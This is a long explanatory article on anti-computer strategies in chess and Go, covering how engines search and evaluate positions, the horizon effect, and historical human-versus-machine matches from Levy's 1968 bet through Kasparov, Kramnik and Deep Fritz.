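# Anti-computer strategies in chess and Go, and what became of the engines' weaknesses

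## How chess and Go programs choose moves, and what counts as exploiting one

Anti-computer strategy is a way of playing chess, Go and similar games that targets the weaknesses of a computer opponent. The player looks for moves that lead to positions the program scores wrongly, rather than the best moves against a perfect opponent, and will often accept a slightly worse position to get there. Chess players have done this since the 1960s and were still doing it in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016, and Go programs have since become far stronger than any human. Yet people choosing their own moves have beaten some of the best programs with the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring of the program's stones.

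To see why such methods work at all, it helps to know how the programs pick their moves.

### Look-ahead and evaluation

An engine is a program that plays or analyses chess or Go. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic design as two functions working together. The search function tries out sequences of moves, much as human players do in their heads. The evaluation function gives a position a numerical score without looking further ahead.

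An engine's search can almost never reach the end of the game, so the engine has to stop early and evaluate the position it has reached. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

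Shannon's estimate, which he offered only as an illustration, scores each side in units of one pawn and subtracts Black's total from White's. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, and a bishop or a knight 3. The king counts 200, more than everything else together, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. Each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) lowers its side's score by 0.5, and each legal move adds 0.1. Suppose White has an extra bishop and Black has two extra pawns. Material alone gives White 3 − 2 = +1. But two of White's pawns are isolated and none of Black's are, which subtracts 1.0, and White has 28 legal moves to Black's 34, which subtracts another 0.6. The total is −0.6, so the formula rates Black slightly ahead. Shannon acknowledged that principles like these have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that probably any of them will be contradicted by particular positions, and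 much of anti-computer play consists of finding those positions.

Minimax is the rule that combines evaluation with look-ahead. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to evaluate. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the lowest of its three scores. The three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the one worth +1. The same method works at any depth, alternating between the highest and lowest scores. Programmers count depth in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so this example is two plies deep.

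Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer as a full search but evaluates fewer positions. Once the engine has found that White's first move guarantees +1, it examines the second. If the first Black reply it tries scores −7, it can skip the other two, because they could only lower the value of a move that is already worse than the first. Pruning saves more when the engine tries good moves early. With 36 legal moves in every position, a four-ply search ends in about 1.7 million positions, but with ideal move ordering alpha-beta has to evaluate fewer than 3,000 of them. This lets an engine search up to twice as deep with the same effort.

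The evaluation function means little in the middle of a fight. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, one side is nine points ahead for a single ply. Shannon therefore wanted the machine to follow captures and checks until the position was quiet, and later engines routinely did this. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016, worked. Its evaluation was still a weighted sum of hand-written features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and it examined about 70 million positions a second. It also used extra rules to cut branches that alpha-beta could not prove irrelevant. One of these rules assumes that moving is better than passing. This is nearly always true, but it fails in some endgames where every available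 move does damage, and Stockfish used simple tests to recognise those endgames.

An engine of this type can fail because the decisive event lies just beyond the last ply it searched, which is called the horizon effect. It can also fail because its evaluation function is wrong about a position that no practical search will resolve. In a fortress, for example, the side with less material holds a draw because the other side cannot break through.

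### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax did badly in Go, where an empty board offers 361 points to play on and the number of stones on each side is a poor guide to who is ahead. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), an alternative that appeared in 2006, deliberately skipped moves. Plaat recalls how strange this looked, because generations of researchers had learned that a search must try every move in case a harmless-looking one might lead to a deep attack. MCTS adds one position at a time to its tree and puts most of its effort into moves that look promising. Early versions scored a new position by playing games from it to the end, largely at random, and averaging the results.

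AlphaGo and its successors added neural networks. A policy network gives every legal move a probability, in effect a guess at what the search will choose. A value network estimates who is winning. A single network produces both outputs in AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 engine for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine of the early 2020s.

The search then repeats one routine. It starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree, at each step following the move that maximises

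Q + C·P·√N / (1 + n)

until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network scores that position, and the search adds the score to the running average of every move along the path. Each such round is one visit, or playout. In the version that Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, set out for AlphaZero, the symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the average score of all visits that have gone through the move so far, for the player whose turn it is. It runs from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).
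- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N is the number of visits to the position in which the player must choose.
- n is the number of those visits that went on to this particular move.
- C sets how much weight exploration gets. It grows slowly as the search goes on.

Q favours moves that have done well in the search so far. The other term favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has visited little. Once the search has used its allotted visits, the engine normally plays the most visited move.

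The search can overlook a strong move if its P is very low. In an invented example, C = 1 and N = 100. Move A has P = 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B has P = 0.3, 19 visits and an average of 0.05, so it scores 0.20 and gets the next visit. Move X has P = 0.001 and no visits. AlphaZero starts unvisited moves at Q = 0, so X scores 0.01. If A keeps averaging 0.10, the search will not try X until it has spent more than 10,000 visits, even if X is the winning move or the opponent's refutation of the engine's whole plan.

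Averaging adds a further delay. Minimax changes a line's score as soon as the search finds one refutation, whereas in MCTS the refutation has to collect enough visits to pull the average down. If the value network misjudges the positions that follow, extra visits mostly add more wrong evaluations to the average. AlphaZero could waste few visits, since by Silver and colleagues' count it searched only 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It still won their match because its network directed the search to the right moves most of the time.

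### Self-play and Elo ratings

AlphaZero's network learned from self-play, that is, from games the engine played against itself, starting from random play and knowing only the rules. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), v is the result the value output predicted, π is the share of visits the search gave to each move, and p is the policy output. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Training rewards the network for predicting who wins its own games and which moves its own search will prefer. The formula does not measure results against opponents who play differently.

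Self-play may leave weaknesses in an engine, although easy exploits should turn up during training and disappear, because the opponent is always exactly as strong as the engine and benefits from every weakness. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) discusses this argument and its limits. Real training is finite, and self-play can go round in circles in games with a rock-paper-scissors structure, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some researchers expected such circles to fade at high levels of skill in a game like Go. Also, if both copies of the engine avoid a kind of position, the network gets almost no practice in it.

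Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength, convert the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. A player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 64% for a gap of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its 100-game match against Stockfish, a score of 64%, which suggests it was about 100 points stronger.

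KataGo gets stronger with more visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that a strong KataGo network with no search, playing the policy network's choices directly, would rate about 2,740, the level of a weak professional, on a scale where the best human then stood at 3,845. With 512 visits a move, they put the same network at about 4,500, which by the rating formula gives it a 98% chance of beating the best human. They reached these figures by chaining results between several engines. This method assumes that rating gaps add up, so that if A is 300 points better than B, and B is 300 better than C, then A should be 600 better than C. The assumption fails when one player has an exploit against another.

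### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with one liberty is in atari. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the group and remove its stones from the board. If two opposing groups surround each other, the one with more liberties will usually capture the other, so a player who miscounts can lose dozens of points at once.

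An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone played into either would have no liberties.

Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi. A common value is 6.5, and the half point rules out ties. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and puts several handicap stones on the board before White's first move.

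### What makes a weakness an exploit

A blind spot is a class of positions that an engine consistently misjudges. An exploit is a repeatable way to steer the engine into a blind spot and win or draw because of it. Shannon anticipated a crude exploit before anyone had programmed a computer to play chess. If a machine always makes the same move in the same position, anyone who has beaten it once can win again by repeating the same game. His remedy was to let the machine choose at random between moves of nearly equal value. This counters a memorised game but does much less about a blind spot, because the alternatives may well lead to positions of the same kind.

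Every case can be assessed by asking whether the engine misjudges a class of positions, whether an opponent can steer it into such positions, and whether this produces wins or draws repeatedly.

Many striking failures are hard to exploit because the engine chooses half of the moves, so an opponent can't easily steer the game toward them. Composed chess puzzles are one example. Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on positions that people can solve but engines find hard, in part, they suggest, because such positions can be very different from those in the training games. An engine may badly misjudge a position that it would never allow to arise. Go has a similar case. Wang and colleagues discuss 2022 work by Lan and others, who added two stones to a board and got KataGo to play badly when it searched fewer than 50 positions. One of those stones belongs to KataGo's side, so the game record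 implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, and an opponent who could dictate its moves would have easier ways to win.

Repeated wins matter because a weaker player sometimes wins by chance. A player rated 400 points below an engine has an expected score of 9%, so one win in ten games needs no special explanation. Against the 98% favourite described above, three wins in a row would happen by chance about once in 90,000 attempts, so an observer who sees them should start looking for an exploit. Draws can also be evidence of one, since someone who draws every game against an engine rated 400 points higher scores 50% instead of the expected 9%.

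Game theory has a stricter measure called exploitability, which is the result that perfect play would guarantee minus the result the engine gets against the opponent best suited to beating it. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute the figure for full-size chess or Go. Even if someone could, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*, it would not distinguish a strong chess engine that loses to one very clever line of play from an engine that resigns every game, because both are maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how hard the winning method is to find, for example by how much training another program needs to learn it. For human opponents, the equivalent is how much study the method takes and whether a player can carry it out without a computer's help.

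A player can beat an engine repeatedly by being stronger, without exploiting it. The clearest sign of an exploit is a result that ratings cannot explain. Wang and colleagues looked for such a result, and the programs they trained to beat KataGo lose to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. They also tracked how much computing the training took, to rule out the trivial "attack" of building a better KataGo.

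The distinction is harder to draw in the early decades of computer chess, when masters beat every program whatever style they chose. A master's win over a 1970s program is therefore weak evidence of an exploit, even if the master deliberately played anti-computer chess. The evidence would be stronger if the same player scored better against the program with anti-computer play than with their normal style.

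## 1968 to 1997: quiet play and the horizon effect in chess

### David Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who had easily beaten a program at a conference a few weeks earlier, offered to bet McCarthy £500 that he was wrong. Levy's salary was £895 a year. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalls that Donald Michie, who ran the workshop they were attending, immediately took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Two more researchers joined later and Michie raised his share, which brought the total to £1,250.

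For most of the decade no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile. Levy did play several programs at once in a public display, and Creative Computing (1977) reported that he tried to take them "out of book" as soon as possible and then played somewhat closed positional games. An opening book is a stored set of opening moves that a program plays without searching, so an unusual early move forces it to rely on its own search and evaluation.

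The match that settled the bet took place in Toronto in August 1978. Levy's opponent was Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, which ran on a mainframe in Minnesota. Writing a few weeks later, Levy (1978) described his strategy as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully" until the program damaged its own position. In the oral history, he explained that before each move he checked for tactical sequences of three, five or perhaps seven moves that would cost him material. If there were none, he played for a goal too distant for the program's search to reach. In one game he played the English Opening and set up, as White, the formation he knew best from playing the Sicilian Defence as Black, aiming for a type of endgame that he knew would favour him. Chess 4.7 had no long-term plan, and it occasionally weakened its position slightly or moved a piece away from an area that Levy meant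 to enter much later.

Levy drew the first game after underestimating a sacrifice and reaching an endgame three pawns down, which the program failed to win. He later said that he had overdone the waiting. He won the next two games and needed only half a point from the remaining three to win the bet. As an experiment, he chose a sharp, unsound opening in game four and tried to out-calculate the program, but he lost. He went back to waiting in game five and won, making the score 3½–1½, and the sixth game was not played.

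That score alone is no evidence of an exploit, because Levy put Chess 4.7 at least 200 rating points below himself, and a 200-point favourite should score about 3.8 out of 5. It is more interesting that he scored 3½ out of 4 with quiet play and lost the one game in which he played sharp, risky chess, his normal style against people. But that one game had a bad opening, so the comparison can only suggest that the quiet style helped.

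Levy also won a second bet, of $1,000 for five years. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer world champion, 4–0, although he thought one game may have been a forfeit after a hardware fault. He had prepared with another international master, Danny Kopec, who helped him develop the do-nothing strategy further.

The strategy stopped working in December 1989, when Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University and the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat Levy 4–0. He got a very good position in the first game and still lost. "The program could just see too much," he said. He had not competed seriously for more than ten years, but lack of practice had not stopped him against Cray Blitz. The bigger change was that the machines had become stronger. Thompson (1990), who had built the chess machine Belle, wrote that shop-bought computers now played at master level and that the best machines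 occasionally beat top grandmasters. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Deep Thought's operator later told Levy that the team had also prepared for him by adding 30 new terms to the evaluation function before the match.

### Losses beyond the last ply

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion turned computer scientist, had already explained much of what went wrong in such programs. Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and discussed it at greater length in his doctoral thesis the following year. If a program can rearrange the moves so that a loss comes after the last ply it searches, its calculations omit the loss, even though it will still happen in the game.

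Suppose a program playing White searches 6 plies, and Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. If White does nothing about it, Black captures the bishop at ply 4. White can delay this by pushing a pawn to attack a black piece, so that Black has to spend a move capturing the pawn. Each such offer costs White one pawn and takes up two plies. With a bishop worth three pawns, White's choices look like this:

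| White's choice | Black captures the bishop at | Score after a 6-ply search | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | ply 4 | −3 | −3 |
| Give up one pawn | ply 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Give up two pawns | ply 8 | −2 | −5 |

The program picks the last line. It expects to end up two pawns down, and the line really leaves it five down.

In a real game the program searches again before every move. Once the first pawn is gone, the bishop is again due to fall at ply 4, and the program looks for two further delays to push the loss beyond its search depth. It can repeat this for as long as it can find delays that lose less than the bishop. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example with a 3-ply search and a trapped bishop, in which the program first throws away a pawn and then gives up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a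 position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive one, in which a program takes a small gain at once because a larger gain lies beyond its search depth. In his example, White has a pawn close to promotion. A program searching three plies pushes the pawn immediately, which forces Black to give up a knight for it but leaves White with a difficult checkmate using only a bishop and a knight. Two quiet bishop moves first would have secured a new queen, but the program does not search far enough to find that.

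Berliner's thesis also describes a problem closer to what Levy exploited. In one endgame, White wins easily by walking the king around the edge of the board to attack Black's pawns. The programs of the time searched about 5 plies, too few to find the plan, and their evaluation functions rewarded a king for standing near the centre. They would move the king to the most central square available and then, having to move again, step back off it. Unlike the bishop example, this one involves no hidden loss, but nothing within the program's search shows which quiet move is useful. Against such an opponent, a human with a plan can improve his position a little on every move, provided he avoids tactical mistakes.

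### Quiescence search, extensions and faster hardware

Programmers tried three main remedies for the horizon effect. The oldest is quiescence search, as Shannon's idea of following captures until the position is quiet came to be called. It prevents the crudest errors but not the loss of the bishop in the table. After ply 6 it is White's turn, and White has no useful capture. The usual procedure, as Berliner describes it, counts a sequence of captures only if it benefits the side that starts it, so the score stays at −2 and the program never searches Black's capture two plies later.

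Programmers could have included more kinds of move, but this would have made the search larger. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, writes that quiescence searches should ideally also follow checks and the advance of pawns close to promotion, but that programs often did this only in simple endgames. They still handled forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and threats of checkmate poorly. Berliner proposed applying the same rules to the whole search, with no fixed depth. His program, CAPS-II, regularly looked 10 plies ahead along a few chosen lines and solved many tactical puzzles, but it did not play a good complete game.

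A search extension makes the program look further along selected lines. Mac Hack, written by Richard Greenblatt and colleagues at MIT in the 1960s, searched two more plies whenever it found a new best line, to check that the line still looked good. In the bishop example, this would reach ply 8 and expose the loss. Berliner objected that two extra plies reveal only whether a one-move threat remains, so the program can still miss a threat that takes two or more moves. Later programs extended lines that contained checks. In 1988 members of the Deep Thought team introduced singular extensions, which search more deeply when one move is much better than every alternative. Each rule helps with certain forcing lines and leaves the rest at the normal depth.

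Faster hardware pushed the horizon back. To hide the loss of the bishop from an 8-ply search, White would have to give up three pawns, which gains nothing because they are worth as much as the bishop. But a program could still make the same mistake when a more valuable piece was at stake. In one of Marsland's examples, a bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal, and Black blocks it with four pawns in succession, losing each one. That uses up 8 plies, and a program whose quiescence search tries only captures concludes that it has saved the queen for four pawns, when the queen is still lost. In 1991 Marsland called the horizon effect "an unresolved defect" of chess programs and wrote that all of them showed it, although those with better quiescence searches were less affected. Go programs later had a similar problem with ladders, whose outcome may depend on stones on the far side of the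 board.

Even so, speed did more for playing strength than Berliner had expected. He had taken the lack of progress between 1968 and 1973 as a sign that the standard design was near its limits. In 1980 Belle, which used special hardware to search deeply, convincingly beat the more selective program Chaos in a play-off for the computer world championship. Belle earned a US master rating in 1983, and by 1989 Deep Thought had reached 2,500 on the US scale, high enough for a player to reasonably hope to become a grandmaster. McCarthy had already written in 1978, when he paid Levy, that he did not mind losing the bet, because he had expected an intelligent program to win it for him and the real progress had come from brute force.

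Searching deeper helps a program most when something decisive happens within the moves it searches. In closed positions, nothing decisive may happen for dozens of moves, and these positions remained difficult for the strongest programs after 1997.

### The AEGON tournaments

Levy was one player, and he had studied chess programs for years. The AEGON tournaments, which the Dutch insurer AEGON sponsored in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, tested many people against many programs. Every game paired a human with a computer. The tournaments grew to 50 humans and 50 computers, and the humans ranged from grandmasters to much weaker players.

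| Year | Humans | Computers | Humans' share of points | Best human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 57½ | 23 | 71.4% | 5 out of 5 (Ad van den Berg, Fred van der Vliet) |
| 1993 | 93½ | 98½ | 48.7% | 5½ out of 6 (David Bronstein, John Nunn) |
| 1996 | 137½ | 162½ | 45.8% | 6 out of 6 (Yasser Seirawan) |
| 1997 | 148½ | 151½ | 49.5% | 6 out of 6 (Yona Kosashvili) |

The 1989 figures come from the Chess Programming Wiki's *Aegon 1989* and must be slightly off, because they add up to 80½ and the total should be a whole number when every finished game is worth one point. The error is too small to matter for the trend. Sources disagree about when the computers first won. Chesspedia gives 1996, but The Independent's *Chess* column reported at the time that the machines had outscored the humans for the first time in 1993, and its totals match the 192 games of that event.

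The best humans did well throughout. Fred van der Vliet scored 6 out of 7 in 1986, Martin Voorn and Alexander Jongsma each scored 6 out of 6 in the next two years, and Jeroen Piket shared the top score of 5 out of 6 in 1990. John van der Wiel, a Dutch grandmaster who became known as a specialist in anti-computer chess, won all six of his games in 1991, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Aegon 1991*. The average entrant was no longer ahead of the programs by 1993, but the strongest players could still win every game in 1997.

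It is harder to say how much of this the specialists owed to anti-computer play. Regular entrants faced only computers at the event each year, so they had good reason to study how the programs played. But a grandmaster whose general skill is enough to win 80% of such games will win six in a row about 26% of the time, and the later fields included several grandmasters. Perfect scores at the top would therefore be expected even if nobody had used a special method.

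### Kasparov and Deep Blue, 1996

Kasparov played Deep Blue over six games in Philadelphia in February 1996 and lost the first, which was open and unbalanced. No world champion had lost a game to a computer at normal tournament speed before. According to *Human vs. Machine*, an article on Chess.com, Kasparov said afterwards that he had not known what to expect because he had no access to the machine's earlier games. Over the following games he worked out how to play against it, aiming for long-term positional advantages and keeping the position closed, with as many pieces on the board as possible.

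In the second game Kasparov restricted Deep Blue's pieces from the opening on and won after 73 moves. He won three of the last five games, drew the other two, and won the match 4–2. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, recall a general feeling that he was getting stronger as the match went on and would have increased his lead in a longer one. The match is better evidence for anti-computer play than Levy's, because Kasparov's results improved when he changed his approach. However, he was also learning about an unfamiliar opponent, which alone would have helped him.

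### The 1997 rematch

IBM prepared for this style. By the May 1997 rematch in New York, Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the year before. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked on it full-time since August 1996, and several other grandmasters had tested it. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who worked on game-playing programs, thought the greatest progress was in the evaluation function, where the team had tried to improve the machine's play in the kinds of position computers traditionally handled badly.

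Kasparov prepared for the older kind of program. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an essay published in Time soon after his 1997 match against Deep Blue, he summarised the conventional anti-computer advice he had followed: avoid early confrontations, play slowly, outmanoeuvre the machine until it makes positional mistakes, and then make no tactical errors at the climax.

| Game | Kasparov's colour | How he played | Result for Kasparov |
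|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Quiet Réti Opening, later giving up material for a better position | Win |
| 2 | Black | Passive, closed line of the Ruy Lopez | Loss |
| 3 | White | Rare first move, to take Deep Blue out of its opening book | Draw |
| 4 | Black | An opening he had never used in a tournament, with a cramped position | Draw |
| 5 | White | Low-key opening, then a better endgame | Draw |
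| 6 | Black | Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played | Loss in 19 moves |

Game 1 went as planned. Kasparov gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, on the theory that computers misjudge such trades, and he won without moving any piece past the middle of the board.

In game 2 he again aimed for a closed position, and this time Deep Blue outplayed him. At one point it could have won material with its queen, but it chose a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov thought only the world's best players could find that move, and he later suggested that a human had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat explain the choice more simply, by the depth of the search. The machine spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three, and as it searched deeper, the score of the queen move fell because Kasparov would have got a good position in return for the material. The bishop move kept the gain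 without that drawback. Berliner had described programs that grabbed such gains too early, and here the search was deep enough to avoid that mistake.

The horizon effect did appear at the end of the same game. Kasparov resigned, and analysts soon found that he could apparently have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. The line ran slightly beyond the depth of Deep Blue's search. Kasparov had planned to exploit the limits of that search, but he wrote that he had not looked for a draw because he trusted the machine not to allow one.

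Observers still disagree about Kasparov's seventh move in game 6, a pawn move that allowed White to sacrifice a knight for a powerful attack. Schaeffer and Plaat believe that he mixed up the order of two moves. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he took a deliberate risk, knowing about the sacrifice but assuming that the position was not in Deep Blue's opening book and that the machine would retreat its knight if left to itself. One of his advisers, Michael Khodarkovsky, also called the move a gamble that the machine would avoid being behind in material. If the wiki and Khodarkovsky are right, Kasparov lost the match because of an anti-computer move. Deep Blue made the sacrifice and won the match 3½–2½.

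### Did the style cost Kasparov his own strengths?

Kasparov was at his best in sharp positions where he held the initiative, and he later wrote that in playing anti-computer chess he had also been playing anti-Kasparov chess. In the Time essay he concluded that there should be no special anti-computer strategy, and that to beat Deep Blue he needed thorough opening preparation, concentration and a great deal of calculation. Schaeffer and Plaat partly agree, listing his choice of openings among the reasons for his defeat, since he avoided the positions in which he felt most comfortable. Both of his losses came in openings that he normally faced as White, because his rival Anatoly Karpov played them as Black.

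The games support this only in part. Kasparov had good positions in games 3, 4 and 5 and missed at least one win in game 4, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought that he had played better overall. His unusual openings did not stop him from getting an advantage in these games, but he failed to convert it. There are other possible reasons for that, including Deep Blue's stubborn defence and the shock of game 2, which he said had ruined his concentration for the rest of the match.

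The 1996 match also counts against a general rule. Kasparov took much the same approach in both matches, scoring 4 points out of 5 with it that year and 2½ out of 6 the next, after the machine's builders had improved its speed and positional judgement. I think these improvements probably mattered more than his choice of style, but six games aren't enough to tell. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, in which he could have tried his normal chess, but IBM retired the machine.

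## 1998 to 2008: closed positions against grandmaster-strength chess programs

Within a few years of the 1997 match, programs on ordinary computers had caught up with Deep Blue. Vladimir Kramnik, who beat Kasparov in their 2000 match for the world title, noticed this while preparing to play Deep Fritz, a German commercial program. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018), he recalls going through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop. He found that Fritz picked the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the move depended on deep calculation, and usually picked a slightly better one when it depended on positional judgement.

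Players could not hope to out-calculate grandmaster-strength programs, so they kept looking for positions in which calculation was of little use. Closed positions were the best known. Müller and Schaeffer list them first among the weaknesses of early-1990s programs, and John van der Wiel used one to beat the program Hiarcs at the 1995 AEGON tournament. Kasparov won this way in 2003, and the method still worked in online blitz in 2008.

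### Why locked pawns caused trouble

Pawns move straight ahead but capture diagonally, so two opposing pawns that meet head to head block each other. Several such pairs side by side form a wall. The players manoeuvre behind it, and the game depends on who opens it, where and when. A player opens it with a pawn break, an advance that offers or forces an exchange of pawns. The exchange opens lines for the rooks and queens.

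Engines often helped to close the position. Their evaluation functions usually rewarded pawn advances for gaining space and taking squares away from enemy pieces, but had no comparable way to detect that one more advance would leave nothing to attack.

The value given to material caused a bigger error. Shannon's formula gives a rook 5 points plus 0.1 for every legal move. On an empty board a rook has 14 moves, which brings its value to 6.4. Behind a wall of pawns it may have none, but it is still worth 5, more than the 3.8 of a knight with all eight of its possible moves. In a closed position the knight may well be the better piece, since it can jump over pawns. Later programs had more detailed rules for rooks, but as Müller and Schaeffer describe them, programs of the 1990s rarely let positional factors outweigh even one pawn. An opponent could therefore sacrifice the exchange, giving up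 a rook for a knight or bishop, and the engine's score would rise by about two points although its winning chances had not improved.

Search did not correct the error, because a pawn break can take 15 or 20 moves (30 to 40 plies) to prepare. Every line the engine could examine ended with the position still closed and nearly the same score. The engine then chose its moves based on small bonuses, such as one for a slightly better rook square, and seemed to a human observer to be shuffling its pieces at random.

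A deeper search may help once the critical position is on the board, but by then it can be too late. Programmers discussed this problem in 2012 in Zulli and Vida's forum thread *Blocked Position (No computer common sense)*. In their example, White has only a king and pawns against two rooks and a bishop, and can draw by not capturing one of the rooks, since the capture would open the pawn wall. Louis Zulli noted that the program Crafty avoided the capture because its search showed that it lost. Robert Hyatt, Crafty's author, replied that the same position might occur at the last ply of a search. The quiescence search would then take the rook and report a large gain, so the engine would play toward the position from many moves away.

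### Kramnik and Deep Fritz in Bahrain, 2002

Four matches between 2002 and 2006 show how well the strongest players could use these weaknesses at normal tournament speed.

| Match | Score, human first | Human wins | Draws | Computer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | 4–4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, 2003 | 2–2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adams–Hydra, 2005 | ½–5½ | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | 2–4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

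In Bahrain, Deep Fritz ran on eight processors and examined about 3.5 million positions a second, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, less than a fiftieth of Deep Blue's speed. Before the first game, the German grandmaster Karsten Müller (2002) predicted that Kramnik would aim for closed positions, but Kramnik's methods were broader. The game list in *Brains in Bahrain (2002)* shows that he began with the Berlin Defence, whose main line exchanges queens on move eight and so removes each side's most dangerous attacking piece.

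He won games 2 and 3 and led 3–1 at the halfway point, which the Chess Programming Wiki credits to his anti-computer strategy. He then blundered a piece in game 5 and lost. He was still a point ahead, so he tried a sacrifice in game 6, but it lost him the game. In game 7 he got what ChessBase (2002), which publishes Fritz, called a typical anti-computer position, but he could not exploit it and had to defend for a draw. Game 8 was also drawn.

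He lost one game through an oversight and the other after a sacrifice he did not have to make, so neither loss came from playing too quietly. Game 7 is better evidence against the strategy, because he reached the kind of position he was looking for and still gained nothing from it.

### Kasparov's wall of pawns, 2003

Kasparov played another version of the program, X3D Fritz, over four games in New York in November 2003. He drew the first game and lost the second. The pawn structure in the second game resembled that of the King's Indian Defence, in which computers had traditionally not done well (Schulz, 2003). Kasparov was doing well with Black until he blundered in time trouble, according to ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* (2003).

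The third game became the best-known example of a closed position against a strong program. Chess players name squares by column, a to h, and by row, 1 to 8 counted from White's side. By move 12, Kasparov's white pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3 and Fritz's black pawns on b7, c6, d5 and e4 blocked each other. Fritz had pushed its e-pawn to e4 on move 10, which gained space and closed the centre. Müller (2003) marked the move as a mistake for a computer.

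Each side then had one main plan. Black's was to move the knight from f6 and advance the f- and g-pawns against White's kingside, which Müller recommended on moves 18 and 21. Fritz moved the knight off f6 on move 19 but put it back three moves later, and it never moved the f-pawn. Müller wondered whether the programmers had discouraged Fritz from moving the pawns in front of its own king. Such a rule makes sense in an open position, but here it would have prevented Black's only active plan.

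Kasparov played on the other side of the board. On move 16 he captured the black pawn on a5, which cleared a path for his own a-pawn. Before using it, he walked his king to safety behind the pawns and guarded against tactical tricks. The a-pawn reached a6 on move 29 and broke up Black's queenside. This break came 17 moves by each side, or 34 plies, after the pawns locked.

Fritz's team resigned for it on move 45. ChessBase reported that the engine's score was still only about a pawn and a half in White's favour. White was one pawn ahead, so the score was little more than a count of material. It did not reflect that Kasparov's b-pawn now had no black pawn in its way, or that his rooks were about to enter along the a-file.

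Fritz had White in game 4 and opened with the queen's pawn. Greengard (2003) found this surprising, because computers almost always opened with the king's pawn against humans to get more open positions. Fritz's team had a particular line in mind. The game was short and sharp, and ended in a draw.

One game can't show how often Kasparov would have managed this, but he got good closed positions in two consecutive games, one with each colour, and lost one of them because of time trouble. A ChessBase retrospective agreed that he had been on top for most of the match, but said four games were too few to compare the two players' strength.

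### Adams and Kramnik lose, 2005 and 2006

To win from a closed position, a player eventually has to open it, and calculation then matters again. In 2005 Rustam Kasimdzhanov, then the champion of the world chess federation, FIDE, gained a strategic advantage against a computer in New York. One grandmaster in the audience estimated that he would have had about an 80% chance of winning against another top grandmaster. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines*, he apparently opened the position too early. He was later down to less than three minutes against the computer's 35, and settled for a draw by repetition.

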